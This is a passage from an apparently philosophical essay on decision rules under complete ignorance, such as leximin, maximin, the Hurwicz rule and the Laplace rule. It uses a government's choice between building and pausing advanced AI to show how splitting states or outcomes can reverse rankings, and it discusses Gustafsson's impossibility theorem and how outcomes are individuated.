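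This limits how much irrelevant facts can affect the ranking. If there may or may not be life on Mars in each of s1, s2 and s3, listing both possibilities everywhere gives six states and leaves the ranking unchanged. Likewise, if Alice doesn't know Bob's soccer team whichever composer he prefers, and she splits both states by team, Bach yields 2, 2, 0 and 0, and Stravinsky yields 0, 0, 1 and 1. The two lowest outcomes tie, and Bach wins the third comparison by 2 to 1, so it still ranks first, as it did before she thought about soccer. In Nehama's story she splits only one state because she already knows which team Bob supports if he prefers Bach.

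One could therefore defend leximin by requiring anyone who draws a distinction to draw it in every state. This works for Mars, but some distinctions make sense in only some states. For example, only s2 has a dangerous rival, so the government can distinguish a foreign rival from a domestic one only there. If it does, s2 becomes two states while s1 and s3 each remain one. The government could split s1 and s3 too, but it would need a different distinction, and leximin has no rule for whether to make that split.

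Copying every state the same number of times doesn't change the ranking, so the ranking depends only on the proportions in which the original states are divided. Listing s1 once and s2 twice is equivalent to listing s1 fifty times and s2 a hundred times. In that respect, choosing a partition is like giving each original state a weight, such as one quarter for s1, one half for s2 and one quarter for s3. Build wins whenever s2 has more weight than s1.

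### Leximin as a limit of weighted sums

One can make the weights explicit with a formula. Let $u(x,s)$ be the value of option $x$ in state $s$, and give each option the score

$$V_r(x) = -\sum_s e^{-r\,u(x,s)},$$

where $r$ is a positive number. The term $e^{-r\,u(x,s)}$ works as a penalty that shrinks quickly as the outcome improves, and the option with the smallest total penalty has the highest score. A larger $r$ makes the penalties for bad outcomes larger relative to those for better ones. As $r$ grows, the ranking by $V_r$ comes to agree with state-counting leximin.

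To see why, group the states by outcome level. The difference between the scores of $x$ and $y$ is

$$V_r(x) - V_r(y) = \sum_a \bigl[C(y,a) - C(x,a)\bigr]\,e^{-ra}.$$

Levels at which both options have the same number of states drop out. Let $a^*$ be the lowest level at which the numbers differ. Dividing by $e^{-ra^*}$, which is positive and so doesn't affect the sign, leaves

$$C(y,a^*) - C(x,a^*) + \sum_{a > a^*} \bigl[C(y,a) - C(x,a)\bigr]\,e^{-r(a-a^*)}.$$

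Every term in the remaining sum shrinks towards zero as $r$ grows. For large enough $r$, the sign is therefore that of $C(y,a^*) - C(x,a^*)$, which is positive exactly when $x$ has fewer states at level $a^*$, matching the definition of state-counting leximin. If the counts match at every level, the scores are equal, and leximin also ranks the options equally.

With extinction, the standoff, life without advanced AI and safe AI at 0, 4, 5 and 9, setting $r = 1$ is already enough to reproduce the reversals. On the original table,

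$$V_1(\text{Build}) = -(e^0 + e^{-4} + e^{-9}) \approx -1.018$$

$$V_1(\text{Pause}) = -(e^0 + 2e^{-5}) \approx -1.013$$

and Pause has the higher score. Splitting s2 adds another $e^{-4}$, about 0.018, to Build's penalty and another $e^0$, which is 1, to Pause's:

| States listed | Build's score | Pause's score | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, s2 and s3 | −1.018 | −1.013 | Pause |
| s2 split in two | −1.037 | −2.013 | Build |
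| s1 and s2 each split in two | −2.037 | −2.020 | Pause |

The two options are nearly equal on the first and third lines because their extinctions cancel, leaving only the small penalties for better outcomes. On the second line, one extra extinction outweighs everything else.

For very small $r$, the same formula ranks options almost exactly as the Laplace rule does, by the sum of their values. On the original table, Build's values add up to 13 and Pause's to 10, so Build scores higher until $r$ reaches about 0.66, when Pause overtakes it. As $r$ rises, the formula becomes more averse to bad outcomes and moves from the Laplace rule towards leximin, but it counts each listed state once at every value of $r$. In welfare economics, where people take the place of states, $r$ measures aversion to inequality. According to *Extreme inequality aversion without separability*, Hammond and Meyer, in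 separate papers from 1975, and later Lambert provided the formal result linking leximin to extreme inequality aversion.

The closer together the outcomes are, the larger $r$ must be. With $n$ states and a gap of $g$ between $a^*$ and the next level up, any $r$ above $(\ln n)/g$ is enough. Suppose one option yields 0.01, 0.01 and 1 in three states, and another yields 0, ⅔ and ⅔. Leximin ranks the first higher because its worst outcome is 0.01 rather than 0. The formula ranks the second higher until $r$ reaches about 69, because at lower values one penalty for a 0 is smaller than two penalties for a 0.01. *Lexicographic Optimization* (Abernethy, Schapire and Syed, 2024) uses pairs of this kind to show that the formula's choice can approach leximin's arbitrarily slowly.

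They also show that the two can disagree however large $r$ is when there are infinitely many options. In one of their examples, adapted here to eight states, the option that leximin ranks first yields 0 in seven states and 1 in the eighth. Each alternative yields very slightly less than 0 in one state, very slightly more than 0 in six, and only ½ in the last. For every $r$, some alternative has a small enough shortfall for the six tiny gains to outweigh it. This cannot happen in a choice between Build and Pause, which has only two options.

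Replacing 0, 4, 5 and 9 with any other numbers in the same order changes how large $r$ has to be, but not which option wins in the limit. The partition affects which option wins because each listed state contributes one term to the sum. Splitting s2 gives it two terms, which doubles its weight relative to s1.

Keeping the total weight of s2 fixed and dividing it among its parts would prevent this. If the foreign government and the secretive company each had a weight of one half, Pause's penalty for extinction would remain 1, and both scores would match the original table. This protects the ranking from further splits, but the decision-maker must still decide how much weight to give s2 compared with s1, and has no obvious way to do so without probabilities.

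## Whether a rule can be indifferent to how states are split

A decision-maker who cannot say how much s2 should weigh against s1 could look instead for a rule under which splitting a state never changes the ranking. Maximin is one such rule, but it considers only the worst case. Economists and mathematicians began asking in the early 1950s which other rules have this property. Under a few mild conditions, every rule that does depends only on the worst and best cases.

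### The case for duplication invariance

*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), a blog post, traces the subject to Leonid Hurwicz, who wrote a series of short papers in 1951 on how to choose when the evidence is too weak to assign probabilities. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compared the competing rules by the axioms they satisfy, and Kenneth Arrow later helped Hurwicz refine his main result.

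Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, wanted to characterise complete ignorance, in which a person has no information that sets any state apart from the others. Their account also does without the fixed list of states that the usual theories of subjective probability assume.

Duplication invariance fits this picture. When the government splits s2 by whether the rival is a foreign state or a secretive company, it learns nothing about the world. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, explain the requirement by saying that a more detailed description should not change preferences if it changes no outcomes. Evidence about rivals could justify a new ranking, but a completely ignorant government has none. Denœux's investor, who switches companies after splitting one economic scenario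 by whether there is life on Mars, seems to be making a mistake.

The economist Ken Binmore considers duplication invariance an indispensable axiom for decisions under ignorance. According to Gustafsson, Binmore asks why someone who knows nothing about the states should accept that two copies of a state are different but equally probable. Binmore (2017) adds in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that anyone who derives probabilities from a list of states treats the list as final, which would be odd for someone who knows nothing about how likely the states are. He directs this objection at rules that use probabilities, but it applies equally to state-counting leximin, which also relies on the list.

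Every state that anyone would write down, including s1, is a collection of different possibilities, so if each real distinction justified an extra column, the table would have no natural stopping point. This counts against the objection that a government listing both a foreign rival and a domestic one isn't counting anything twice because they really are two possibilities.

### How splitting reverses the Laplace rule

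The Laplace rule treats the listed states as equally probable and ranks options by their expected value. It rests on the principle of indifference, or of insufficient reason, which holds that equal ignorance justifies equal probabilities. Gustafsson uses two small tables, Situations One and Two, to show how splitting states can reverse the rule's ranking.

| Situation One | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|
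| o1 | 8 | 2 |
| o2 | 1 | 7 |

Each state has a probability of ½. The expected utility of option o1 is 8 · ½ + 2 · ½ = 5, and that of o2 is 1 · ½ + 7 · ½ = 4, so o1 ranks higher. We now split S2 in two.

| Situation Two | S1 | S2′ | S2″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| o2 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

Each state now has a probability of ⅓. The expected utility of o1 falls to (8 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4 and that of o2 rises to (1 + 7 + 7)/3 = 5, so o2 ranks higher by expected utility. The worst outcome is 2 for o1 and 1 for o2 in both tables, so leximin ranks o1 first in both.

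Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, thinks the Laplace rule can survive such cases. He takes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which someone draws two balls from an urn that holds two white balls, two black balls, or one of each. If those three possibilities are the states, the probability of a mixed pair is ⅓. If "white, then black" and "black, then white" count separately, there are four states and the probability is ½. Sinn advises someone who sees no reason to favour either list to treat the two lists as equally likely. The probability of a mixed pair is then 5/12, halfway between ⅓ and ½.

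The same method gives S1 a probability of 5/12 in Gustafsson's example, and both options then score exactly 4.5. But someone could also split S2 into three parts, which would give S1 a probability of 1/4. Averaging over all three lists lowers S1's probability to 13/36, and o2 then wins by about 4.83 to 4.17. Sinn's method makes the ranking depend on which lists someone has thought of, which seems no less arbitrary than depending on a single list.

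### Only the best and worst outcomes remain

Suppose we insist that splitting never matters. Arrow and Hurwicz combined this with three other requirements, given here in the form in which Maskin states their theorem:

- The options form a consistent ranking, which doesn't change when someone adds another option.
- An option that is at least as good in every state ranks at least as high.
- Relabelling the states changes nothing.

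The rules that meet all four conditions use only two facts about each option, its worst outcome and its best. Write $m_x$ and $M_x$ for the worst and best outcomes of option $x$. Then

$$m_x \ge m_y \text{ and } M_x \ge M_y \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \text{ ranks at least as high as } y.$$

Each requirement looks harmless on its own, and the proof is short. The version in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* works for three states and is easy to follow with the numbers for Build, which leads to 0, 4 and 9.

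Begin with two states and two options, one that yields 0 and 9 and another that yields 9 and 0. They differ only in which state is which, so they tie. Splitting the second state gives 0, 9, 9 and 9, 0, 0, which must still tie. Relabelling turns 9, 0, 0 into 0, 0, 9. Hence

$$(0, 0, 9) \sim (0, 9, 9),$$

where $\sim$ means "ranks equally with". Build is at least as good as 0, 0, 9 in every state and no better than 0, 9, 9 in any, so it ranks between two options that tie with each other. It therefore ties with both, and would do so if the 4 were any other number from 0 to 9.

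The result is more alarming when the second state is split into 999 parts instead of two. An option that leads to extinction in one of the thousand states and a golden age in the rest then ties with an option that leads to extinction in 999 of them and a golden age in one.

Every rule in this family ranks Build at least as high as Pause, because both have a worst outcome of 0 but the best outcome is 9 for Build and 5 for Pause. State-counting leximin favoured Pause on the original table because life without advanced AI was better than a standoff. Under the Arrow–Hurwicz conditions, that comparison cannot affect the ranking, but Build's best outcome can, even if Build leads to it only in one far-fetched state.

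The best-known member of the family is the Hurwicz rule, which scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes:

$$H_\alpha(x) = \alpha\, m_x + (1-\alpha)\, M_x.$$

In the Hurwicz rule, the weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures pessimism. Build scores $9(1-\alpha)$ and Pause scores $5(1-\alpha)$, so the rule ranks Build higher whenever $\alpha$ is below 1, even at 0.99. When $\alpha$ is 1, the rule is the same as maximin and the two options tie.

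Milnor narrowed the family to maximin mainly by adding a convexity axiom: if two options tie, an option halfway between them in every state must be at least as good as either. For example, (0, 0, 9) and (0, 9, 0) tie because they differ only in the order of the states, so (0, 4.5, 4.5) must be at least as good, even though its best outcome is only half theirs. Repeating this step halves the best outcome each time. If small changes in value never cause sudden reversals, the best outcome makes no difference in the end, and only the worst matters. Convexity is a preference for hedged bets, though, and not a condition about ignorance.

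Ben Larbi and colleagues proved a similar theorem for people who have no list of states. Their main axiom applies when one action is at least as good as another however both turn out. Adding the same possible outcome to both actions must not make the first rank below the second.

Splitting states never affects outcome-set leximin, but the rule belongs to neither family. An action that could lead to 0 or 5 is at least as good as one that is certain to lead to 0. Adding a 9 to both gives {0, 5, 9} and {0, 9}, and the rule ranks {0, 9} higher. This reversal violates Ben Larbi and colleagues' axiom. In a table of states, the same reversal violates Arrow and Hurwicz's mild dominance requirement.

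### Gustafsson's impossibility theorem

Under the Arrow–Hurwicz conditions, an option that yields 0, 4 and 9 ties with one that yields 0, 5 and 9 in the same three states. Yet the latter is better in the second state and no worse in the others. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* concludes that the conditions become inconsistent as soon as one adds strong statewise dominance. Gustafsson had reached the same point independently and turned it into an impossibility theorem. No rule can combine duplication invariance and strong statewise dominance with these three conditions:

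- **Expansion consistency.** Adding an option leaves the ranking of the others unchanged.
- **Pairwise state symmetry.** If two options are the only ones available and differ only by a swap of their outcomes between two states, neither of which is more probable than the other, the options rank equally.
- **Transitivity.** If x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

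Binmore regards all five as indispensable except strong dominance. He requires only a weaker form of it, in which an option ranks higher than another if it is better in every state.

The proof goes through four tables. Read 1 as extinction and 2 as survival.

| Situation Three | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 2 | 1 |
| o2 | 1 | 2 |

Swapping the two states turns o1 into o2, so by symmetry they rank equally. Now split S2.

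| Situation Four | S1 | S2′ | S2″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| o2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

By duplication invariance, o1 and o2 still rank equally. Add a third option.

| Situation Five | S1 | S2′ | S2″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| o3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| o2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

By expansion consistency, adding o3 does not change how o1 and o2 rank against each other, so they still rank equally. We can compare o2 with o3 by removing o1.

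| Situation Six | S1 | S2′ | S2″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| o2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| o3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Swapping S1 and S2″ turns o2 into o3, so by symmetry they rank equally. By expansion consistency, they also rank equally in Situation Five. Since o1 ties with o2 there, o1 also ties with o3 by transitivity. But o3 leads to survival in S2′, where o1 leads to extinction, and the two have the same outcome in S1 and in S2″. By strong statewise dominance, o3 ranks higher than o1, which contradicts the tie.

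### What each rule gives up

Every rule must either break one of the ties in the proof or violate strong dominance. Under state-counting leximin, the tie in Situation Three disappears in Situation Four, because splitting S2 gives o1 two catastrophic states and o2 only one. The tie also disappears under the Laplace rule, because the expected utility of o1 drops to 4/3 while that of o2 rises to 5/3. Maximin and the Hurwicz rule preserve every tie in the proof, including the last one, and so violate strong dominance.

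Minimax regret ranks options by their largest regret, with the smallest ranked best. An option's regret in a state is the gap between its outcome and the best outcome that any available option has in that state. In Situation Five every option has a largest regret of 1, so all three tie and the rule violates strong dominance.

It also violates expansion consistency, as Denœux shows with the five companies from the investment example. Company B's largest regret is 26 and Company D's is 27, so B ranks first. Adding a sixth company that pays 100 in the second scenario and nothing in the others raises B's largest regret to 30 but leaves D's at 27. D then overtakes B, even though the sixth company is itself far from ranking first.

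| Rule | Situation Four | Situation Five | Condition given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | o1 and o2 tie | All three tie | Strong dominance |
| Hurwicz rule | o1 and o2 tie | All three tie | Strong dominance |
| Outcome-set leximin | o1 and o2 tie | All three tie | Strong dominance |
| Minimax regret | o1 and o2 tie | All three tie | Strong dominance, expansion consistency |
| State-counting leximin | o2 above o1 | o2 and o3 tie, above o1 | Duplication invariance |
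| Laplace rule | o2 above o1 | o2 and o3 tie, above o1 | Duplication invariance |

(The protective criterion gives up transitivity.)

Gustafsson argues that the Laplace rule cannot be rescued by giving equal probabilities to an option's possible outcomes instead of to the states. Options o1 and o3 each have two possible outcomes, 1 and 2, so each would have an expected utility of 1.5. The revised rule would then be indifferent between them, even though one dominates the other.

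### Does symmetry assume equal probabilities?

Gustafsson denies that symmetry amounts to giving the states equal probabilities, since maximin satisfies symmetry too. If it did amount to that, its clash with duplication invariance would be unsurprising, because equal probabilities change when states are split.

Sinn has an argument that goes against this. Imagine an urn with black and white balls in an unknown proportion. You win $100 if you guess the colour of the ball that someone draws. Most people would pay less to play this game than to play with an urn they know to be half black and half white. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa suggested tossing a coin to decide which colour to guess. If the unknown share of black balls is $p$, the chance of winning is

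$$\tfrac12\, p + \tfrac12\,(1-p) = \tfrac12,$$

whatever $p$ is. Someone who is indifferent between guessing black and guessing white should, it seems, also be indifferent to letting the coin decide. But then guessing black in the unknown urn is as good as a known chance of one half. Sinn extends the argument to any number of states. He moves each outcome along by one state, over and over, until every outcome has appeared in every state. Someone ignorant of the states should be indifferent between all of these arrangements. A lottery that picks one at random then gives each outcome a known chance of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states.

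Sinn's argument does derive equal probabilities from symmetry, but only by using the independence axiom, which implies that a lottery between two equally good options is as good as either. Someone who uses maximin has a reason to reject this implication. If you guess black, in the worst case the urn has no black balls and you can't win. If you toss the coin to choose a colour, you have a 50% chance of winning even in the worst case. Under maximin, the coin toss is therefore better than either guess, although the two guesses are equally good. Gustafsson's proof uses neither lotteries nor the independence axiom, so Sinn's argument doesn't show that the proof assumes equal probabilities.

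There is still something strange about how the proof uses symmetry. It treats S1 as on a par with the whole of S2 in Situation Three, and as on a par with S2″, which is only a part of S2, in Situation Six. No one who had probabilities could do both unless S2′ had a probability of zero:

$$P(S1) = P(S2') + P(S2'') \ \text{ and } \ P(S1) = P(S2'') \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(S2') = 0.$$

If S2′ had a probability of zero, the advantage of o3 over o1 would not matter and the contradiction would disappear. The theorem therefore depends on a decision-maker who takes S2′ seriously but has no view on whether S1 is more probable than S2″. Complete ignorance may be like that. Someone who disagrees could apply symmetry only to the two-state list, and further splitting would then not change the ranking. But they would have to justify starting from that list, since a different one could give a different ranking.

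One could also deny that o1 and o2 tie in Situation Three and leave them unranked. The proof could not then proceed, because being unranked isn't transitive. Gustafsson thinks that symmetry rules this out, since every advantage of o1 in one state has an exact counterpart for o2 in the other. He could weaken the condition to say only that neither option is better, but he would then have to assume separately that all options can be ranked, as Binmore and all the main rival rules do. His reply is convincing for o1 and o2. A government may still find s1 and s2 too different to compare what is at stake in them, but it would then have no ranking of Build and Pause, which is what it wanted a rule for.

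Symmetry also requires options that differ only by a swap of outcomes between states. Puppe and Schlag point out that there are none when the outcomes possible in one state never occur in another. In their example, a firm faces either a recession or a boom, and any profit in the recession is lower than any profit in the boom. No available plan can be turned into another by swapping its two profits, so symmetry does not restrict how the plans are ranked. A rule that ranked plans only by their profit in the boom would then satisfy all of Milnor's axioms for maximin.

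The Build and Pause table is a case of this kind if the outcomes in each column are the only ones possible there. Life without advanced AI occurs in s1 but not in s2, so the two columns cannot change places. Gustafsson's theorem then applies only if the government thinks a wider range of options is possible, such as a pause that every rival obeys. Assuming a wider range seems reasonable, because a rule for choosing should presumably work for more than the two options the government currently has.

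### Could strong dominance be weaker?

Binmore's own list is consistent, because maximin satisfies everything on it. The contradiction arises only when strong dominance replaces weak dominance, so a defender of duplication invariance will want to know whether strong dominance is needed.

Gustafsson's reason for the principle is that a dominating option has at least one advantage and no disadvantage. In Situation Five, suppose S2′ is the state with a foreign rival and S2″ the one with a secretive company. Option o3 is then a policy that has the same results as o1, except that it also prevents extinction if the rival is foreign. Indifference between the two seems justified only if the decision-maker is certain there is no foreign rival, and in that case the principle doesn't cover S2′, because it covers only states that are possible as far as the decision-maker knows.

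One compromise would be to discard dominated options and then apply maximin. Denœux similarly dropped Company E before applying any of the five rules. In Situation Five, o1 is discarded because o3 dominates it, and o2 and o3 are equally good. In Situation Four, o3 isn't available, so nothing dominates o1, and o1 and o2 are equally good. Adding o3 therefore makes o1 worse than o2, which violates expansion consistency. That violation may be acceptable, since o3 reveals a fault in o1 but not in o2. However, Build and Pause would still tie under maximin, because neither dominates the other.

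Weakening strong dominance would not help the case for leximin. Much of the reason to prefer state-counting leximin to maximin is that it satisfies strong dominance, which maximin violates. Someone willing to give up strong dominance might as well use maximin, which also satisfies duplication invariance.

### Whether the theorem excuses leximin

Gustafsson uses the theorem to defend the Laplace rule. People reject that rule because it depends on how one divides the states, but every plausible rival depends on this too, so the objection "proves too much". One can defend state-counting leximin in the same way, perhaps more strongly, since splitting a state can reverse a leximin ranking only when the worst outcomes tie.

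Rules designed to avoid the Arrow–Hurwicz result have the same trouble. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), a sequel to the earlier blog post, gives up duplication invariance and extends the Hurwicz rule to the outcomes in between. It sorts an option's outcomes from worst to best, $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$, and gives each place in the order its own weight:

$$H(x) = w_1 x_{(1)} + w_2 x_{(2)} + \dots + w_n x_{(n)}.$$

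The weights add up to 1. Equal weights give the Laplace rule, and putting all the weight on the worst outcome gives maximin. If every weight is above zero, the rule satisfies strong dominance. A cautious government with three states might choose weights of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. Build then scores 0.45 and Pause 0.50, so Pause wins. If the government splits s2, it needs four weights, and 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001 would express much the same caution. Build now scores 0.405 and Pause 0.05, so Build wins.

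So leximin's dependence on the partition is not a reason to replace it with the Laplace rule or this one, which also depend on the partition. Replacing it with maximin or the Hurwicz rule would remove the dependence but give up strong dominance.

None of this makes the ranking of Build and Pause any more trustworthy. Gustafsson says that his result doesn't remove the problem. If the division of states is arbitrary, so is the ranking, whichever rule produced it. The theorem is about choosing between rules, but the government has to choose between options, and knowing that the other rules could have misled it in the same way would not help it do that.

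A commenter on the first blog post drew a broader conclusion, that people who refuse to assign probabilities have no principled way to weigh the middle outcomes and therefore have no adequate rule. The theorem gives this view some support, but it doesn't provide the missing probabilities, and deriving them from the list of states brings back the problem in Situations One and Two.

Binmore doubts that any single set of axioms will do for every kind of decision. Savage, who founded the modern theory of subjective probability, thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside what he called a small world, where people can think through in advance everything they might learn. In a large world, they have to revise their list of states as they learn more. The choice between building and pausing AI surely belongs to a large world, so the dependence on partitions is a practical problem as well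 as a theoretical one. Each time analysts discover a new way for a pause to fail or for training to go wrong, the government has to decide whether to add a state, and under state-counting leximin a single added state can reverse the ranking.

A principled way to decide which states are distinct would help. Gustafsson suggests that one could start from the outcomes and count two states as different only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them.

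## Whether AI-caused and rival-caused extinction are the same outcome

Gustafsson suggests telling states apart by their outcomes. To do this, the government must first know which outcomes are the same. The Build and Pause table already contains an answer, since it gives a 0 both to extinction through the AI of the government's own companies in s1 ("own extinction") and to extinction through a rival's AI or attack in s2 ("rival extinction").

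### Three ways to treat the two extinctions

The government could treat both as one outcome, extinction. The worst cases then tie, so the ranking depends on the partition.

The government could also consider one kind of extinction worse than the other. If AI-caused extinction stays at 0 and rival-caused extinction is slightly better, at 0.01, leximin favours Pause at the first comparison, and the second isn't needed. If rival-caused extinction is worse, the values are swapped and leximin favours Build.

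| | Build | Pause | Winner on the original table | Winner with s2 split in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 0, 4, 9 | 0, 5, 5 | Pause | Build |
| Own extinction worse | 0, 4, 9 | 0.01, 5, 5 | Pause | Pause |
| Rival extinction worse | 0.01, 4, 9 | 0, 5, 5 | Build | Build |

Splitting matters only when the worst outcomes tie, so no split can reverse the last two lines. But leximin now ranks the options by their worst outcomes alone, as maximin does. Suppose Build leads to own extinction in one state out of a thousand and to a golden age in the rest, while Pause leads to rival extinction in 999 states and to life without advanced AI in one. If own extinction is even slightly worse than rival extinction, leximin favours Pause.

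Stefánsson has raised a similar objection to lexicographic utility theory, which puts avoiding catastrophe ahead of every other aim. According to *Decision Theory*, he considers the theory hypersensitive to trivial differences in value when harm comes in degrees, as it does in public health. The theory's defenders have replied, but leximin has this same sensitivity by design.

A third possibility is that the two extinctions are different outcomes but equally bad. If the list of states stays the same, this distinction doesn't change the ranking under state-counting leximin, which counts only how many states lead to each level.

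Whether AI-caused and rival-caused extinction count as the same outcome can make a difference to outcome-set leximin. That rule deletes worst outcomes that both sets share, but if the two extinctions are different outcomes, the sets have no extinction in common. The natural extension is to list the value of each outcome once, from worst to best, and compare the lists place by place. Build's list is 0, 4, 9 and Pause's is 0, 5, so Pause wins, as before. But if the government also distinguishes extinction through a foreign government's AI from extinction through a secretive company's, Pause's list becomes 0, 0, 5. Build then wins because its second value is 4 and Pause's is 0.

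| Kinds of extinction listed | Build | Pause | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each option | 0, 4, 9 | 0, 5 | Pause |
| One for Build, two for Pause | 0, 4, 9 | 0, 0, 5 | Build |
| Two for each option | 0, 0, 4, 9 | 0, 0, 5 | Pause |

Splitting states cannot change the rankings of outcome-set leximin, but splitting outcomes can reverse them, much as splitting states can reverse the rankings of state-counting leximin. If the government treated the outcome in every state as a different one, each list would have one entry per state, and the rule would be the same as state-counting leximin.

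### Two principles for telling outcomes apart

The philosopher John Broome looked for a principle of this kind to protect a different requirement, that preferences be transitive. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) retells his example. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering.

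Maurice's preferences run in a circle. The circle disappears if staying at home is really two outcomes, one cowardly and one not. He ranks staying at home without cowardice first, then Rome, then mountaineering, and staying at home as a coward last. But anyone could explain away any circle by splitting outcomes like this, so Broome needed a limit on when it is legitimate. Gustafsson has proposed a variation on Broome's limit:

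- **Individuation by justifiers (Broome).** Two outcomes are different exactly when some difference between them can justify preferring one to the other.
- **Individuation by rational indifference (Gustafsson).** Two outcomes are the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them.

These principles disagree only if rationality can forbid a preference without requiring indifference. Someone who neither prefers one outcome to another nor is indifferent between them has a preferential gap. The usual sign of a gap is that slightly improving one outcome doesn't make the person prefer it. If rationality requires a gap between two outcomes, Broome's principle counts them as the same because no preference between them is justified, while Gustafsson's principle counts them as different. Gustafsson considers this the main advantage of his principle.

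Applied to own and rival extinction, the principles give these results:

| What rationality says about the two extinctions | Broome | Gustafsson | Worst cases of Build and Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| It requires indifference | Same | Same | Tied |
| It requires a preference | Different | Different | Ranked |
| It permits a preference but doesn't require one | Different | Different | Ranked, tied or unranked, depending on the government's attitude |
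| It requires a gap | Same | Different | Tied for Broome, unranked for Gustafsson |

Under either principle, the two extinctions can be different but equally bad outcomes only if the government could rationally prefer one to the other but does not.

Broome suggested another way to stop people from splitting outcomes at will. They may describe outcomes as finely as they like, but rationality requires indifference between any two that don't differ in a way that justifies a preference. Broome thought this was much the same as his principle. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, points out that the two produce different numbers of outcomes. If Maurice's distinction is unjustified, Broome's principle leaves him with a single outcome, while the indifference requirement leaves him with two equally good ones.

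The choice between Broome's principle and the requirement of indifference hardly matters for transitivity, and it doesn't matter for state-counting leximin as long as the states stay fixed. But it matters for a rule that lists every distinct outcome. Suppose no difference between kinds of rival justifies a preference. Broome's principle then gives Pause the list 0, 5, and Pause wins. The requirement of indifference allows Pause to have the list 0, 0, 5 instead, in which case Build wins.

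### Reasons for a preference between them

Of the reasons to treat the two extinctions as different outcomes, responsibility is the most closely tied to who built the AI. A government that lets its companies build a lethal system has a part in killing everyone, whereas one that pauses and is destroyed by a rival's system has failed to prevent a killing by somebody else. Many moral views treat these differently, and decision theory can accommodate them. *Decision Theory* explains that the description of an outcome can include who brought it about, so that one's own lying counts as a different event from other people's.

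Under a rule that compares the worst outcomes first, however, even a small difference in responsibility can decide the ranking. The same entry considers giving a ban on killing innocent people absolute priority over other aims, and objects that very many acts carry some small chance of killing someone. Leximin has a similar problem if own extinction is even slightly worse than rival-caused extinction. As long as Pause cannot lead to own extinction, the mere possibility of s1 rules out Build.

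What this government calls rival extinction is own extinction to the rival. If both used leximin and considered own extinction worse, both would pause, and the danger in s2 would not arise. If both instead considered rival extinction worse, both would build.

It isn't always clear who is responsible, because the company that carries on in secret during a pause might be one of the government's own. Suppose own extinction is the worse kind, and the government counts extinction through this company's AI as own extinction. With the two kinds of rival listed separately, Build yields 0, 4, 4 and 9, and Pause yields 0, 0.01, 5 and 5. The worst outcomes tie again, and Build ranks higher because its second-worst outcome is 4, compared with 0.01 for Pause. Relabelling one company can therefore reverse the ranking, which no split could do while the labels stayed the same.

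Suffering beforehand is another possible reason to treat the two extinctions as different outcomes. An AI might kill everyone within hours, or there might first be a war, with months of hunger and disease. It is surely rational to prefer less suffering, so both principles would count a slow extinction and a quick one as different outcomes. But this distinction depends on how long the extinction takes rather than who causes it, so if both Build and Pause could end in a slow extinction, their worst cases still tie.

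To break the tie, the government would have to believe that one option could lead to something worse than anything the other could. That belief might only reflect that its analysts had tried harder to imagine one disaster than the other. Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, studies maximin as a formal version of the precautionary principle and concludes that precaution has to apply symmetrically. Analysts who imagine a long war after a pause and a painless end after building have not applied it symmetrically. They also have to exclude far-fetched scenarios, which Hansson finds difficult to do in a principled way.

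Extinctions can also differ in what survives. An engineered disease could kill every human and leave most other animals alive, while an AI that used the whole planet for raw materials would leave nothing alive. AIs might also differ in whether they preserve human knowledge or carry on something that people value. These differences can also justify preferring one extinction to another, but like differences in suffering, they depend on how extinction happens and only indirectly on who causes it. If a few people survived, the outcome would not be extinction and would belong higher in the table.

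The case for merging the two outcomes is that the same people die and the same future is lost, no matter whose engineers wrote the code. Broome's account gives this some support. As Filipović explains, Broome holds that a fact can justify distinguishing two outcomes if it changes how good they are. For example, Maurice may distinguish staying home when he could have gone mountaineering from staying home when he could not, if turning down the mountaineering really is cowardly, because the cowardice makes staying home worse. If the goodness of a future depends only on the lives in it, then who caused the extinction does not affect how good the outcome is, and rationality requires indifference between the two.

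Someone who cares about responsibility will reject that view of goodness. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) points out that "rational" in Broome's principle could mean two things. In a thin sense, a preference is rational if it fits with whatever the person wants, so a government that wants to avoid being responsible for extinction may count the two extinctions as different. In a thick sense, what the person wants must also be justified, so the answer depends on whether a government should care about its own responsibility when everyone's life is at stake.

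Responsibility for extinction should probably matter a little, but leximin can't give it just a little weight. Either it makes no difference to how bad extinction is, or it decides the whole choice. Ignoring it seems the smaller mistake for a government choosing on behalf of everyone who would die. The worst cases then tie, and the ranking again depends on how states are divided.

### If the two extinctions cannot be compared

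Hansson also concludes that precaution is possible only when outcomes are comparable in value, since otherwise no one can tell which is worst. A government might well find extinction it causes and extinction a rival causes incomparable if one involves more guilt and the other more suffering. If it treats them as separate outcomes, as Gustafsson's principle allows, leximin's first comparison has no result, so the rule doesn't rank Build and Pause.

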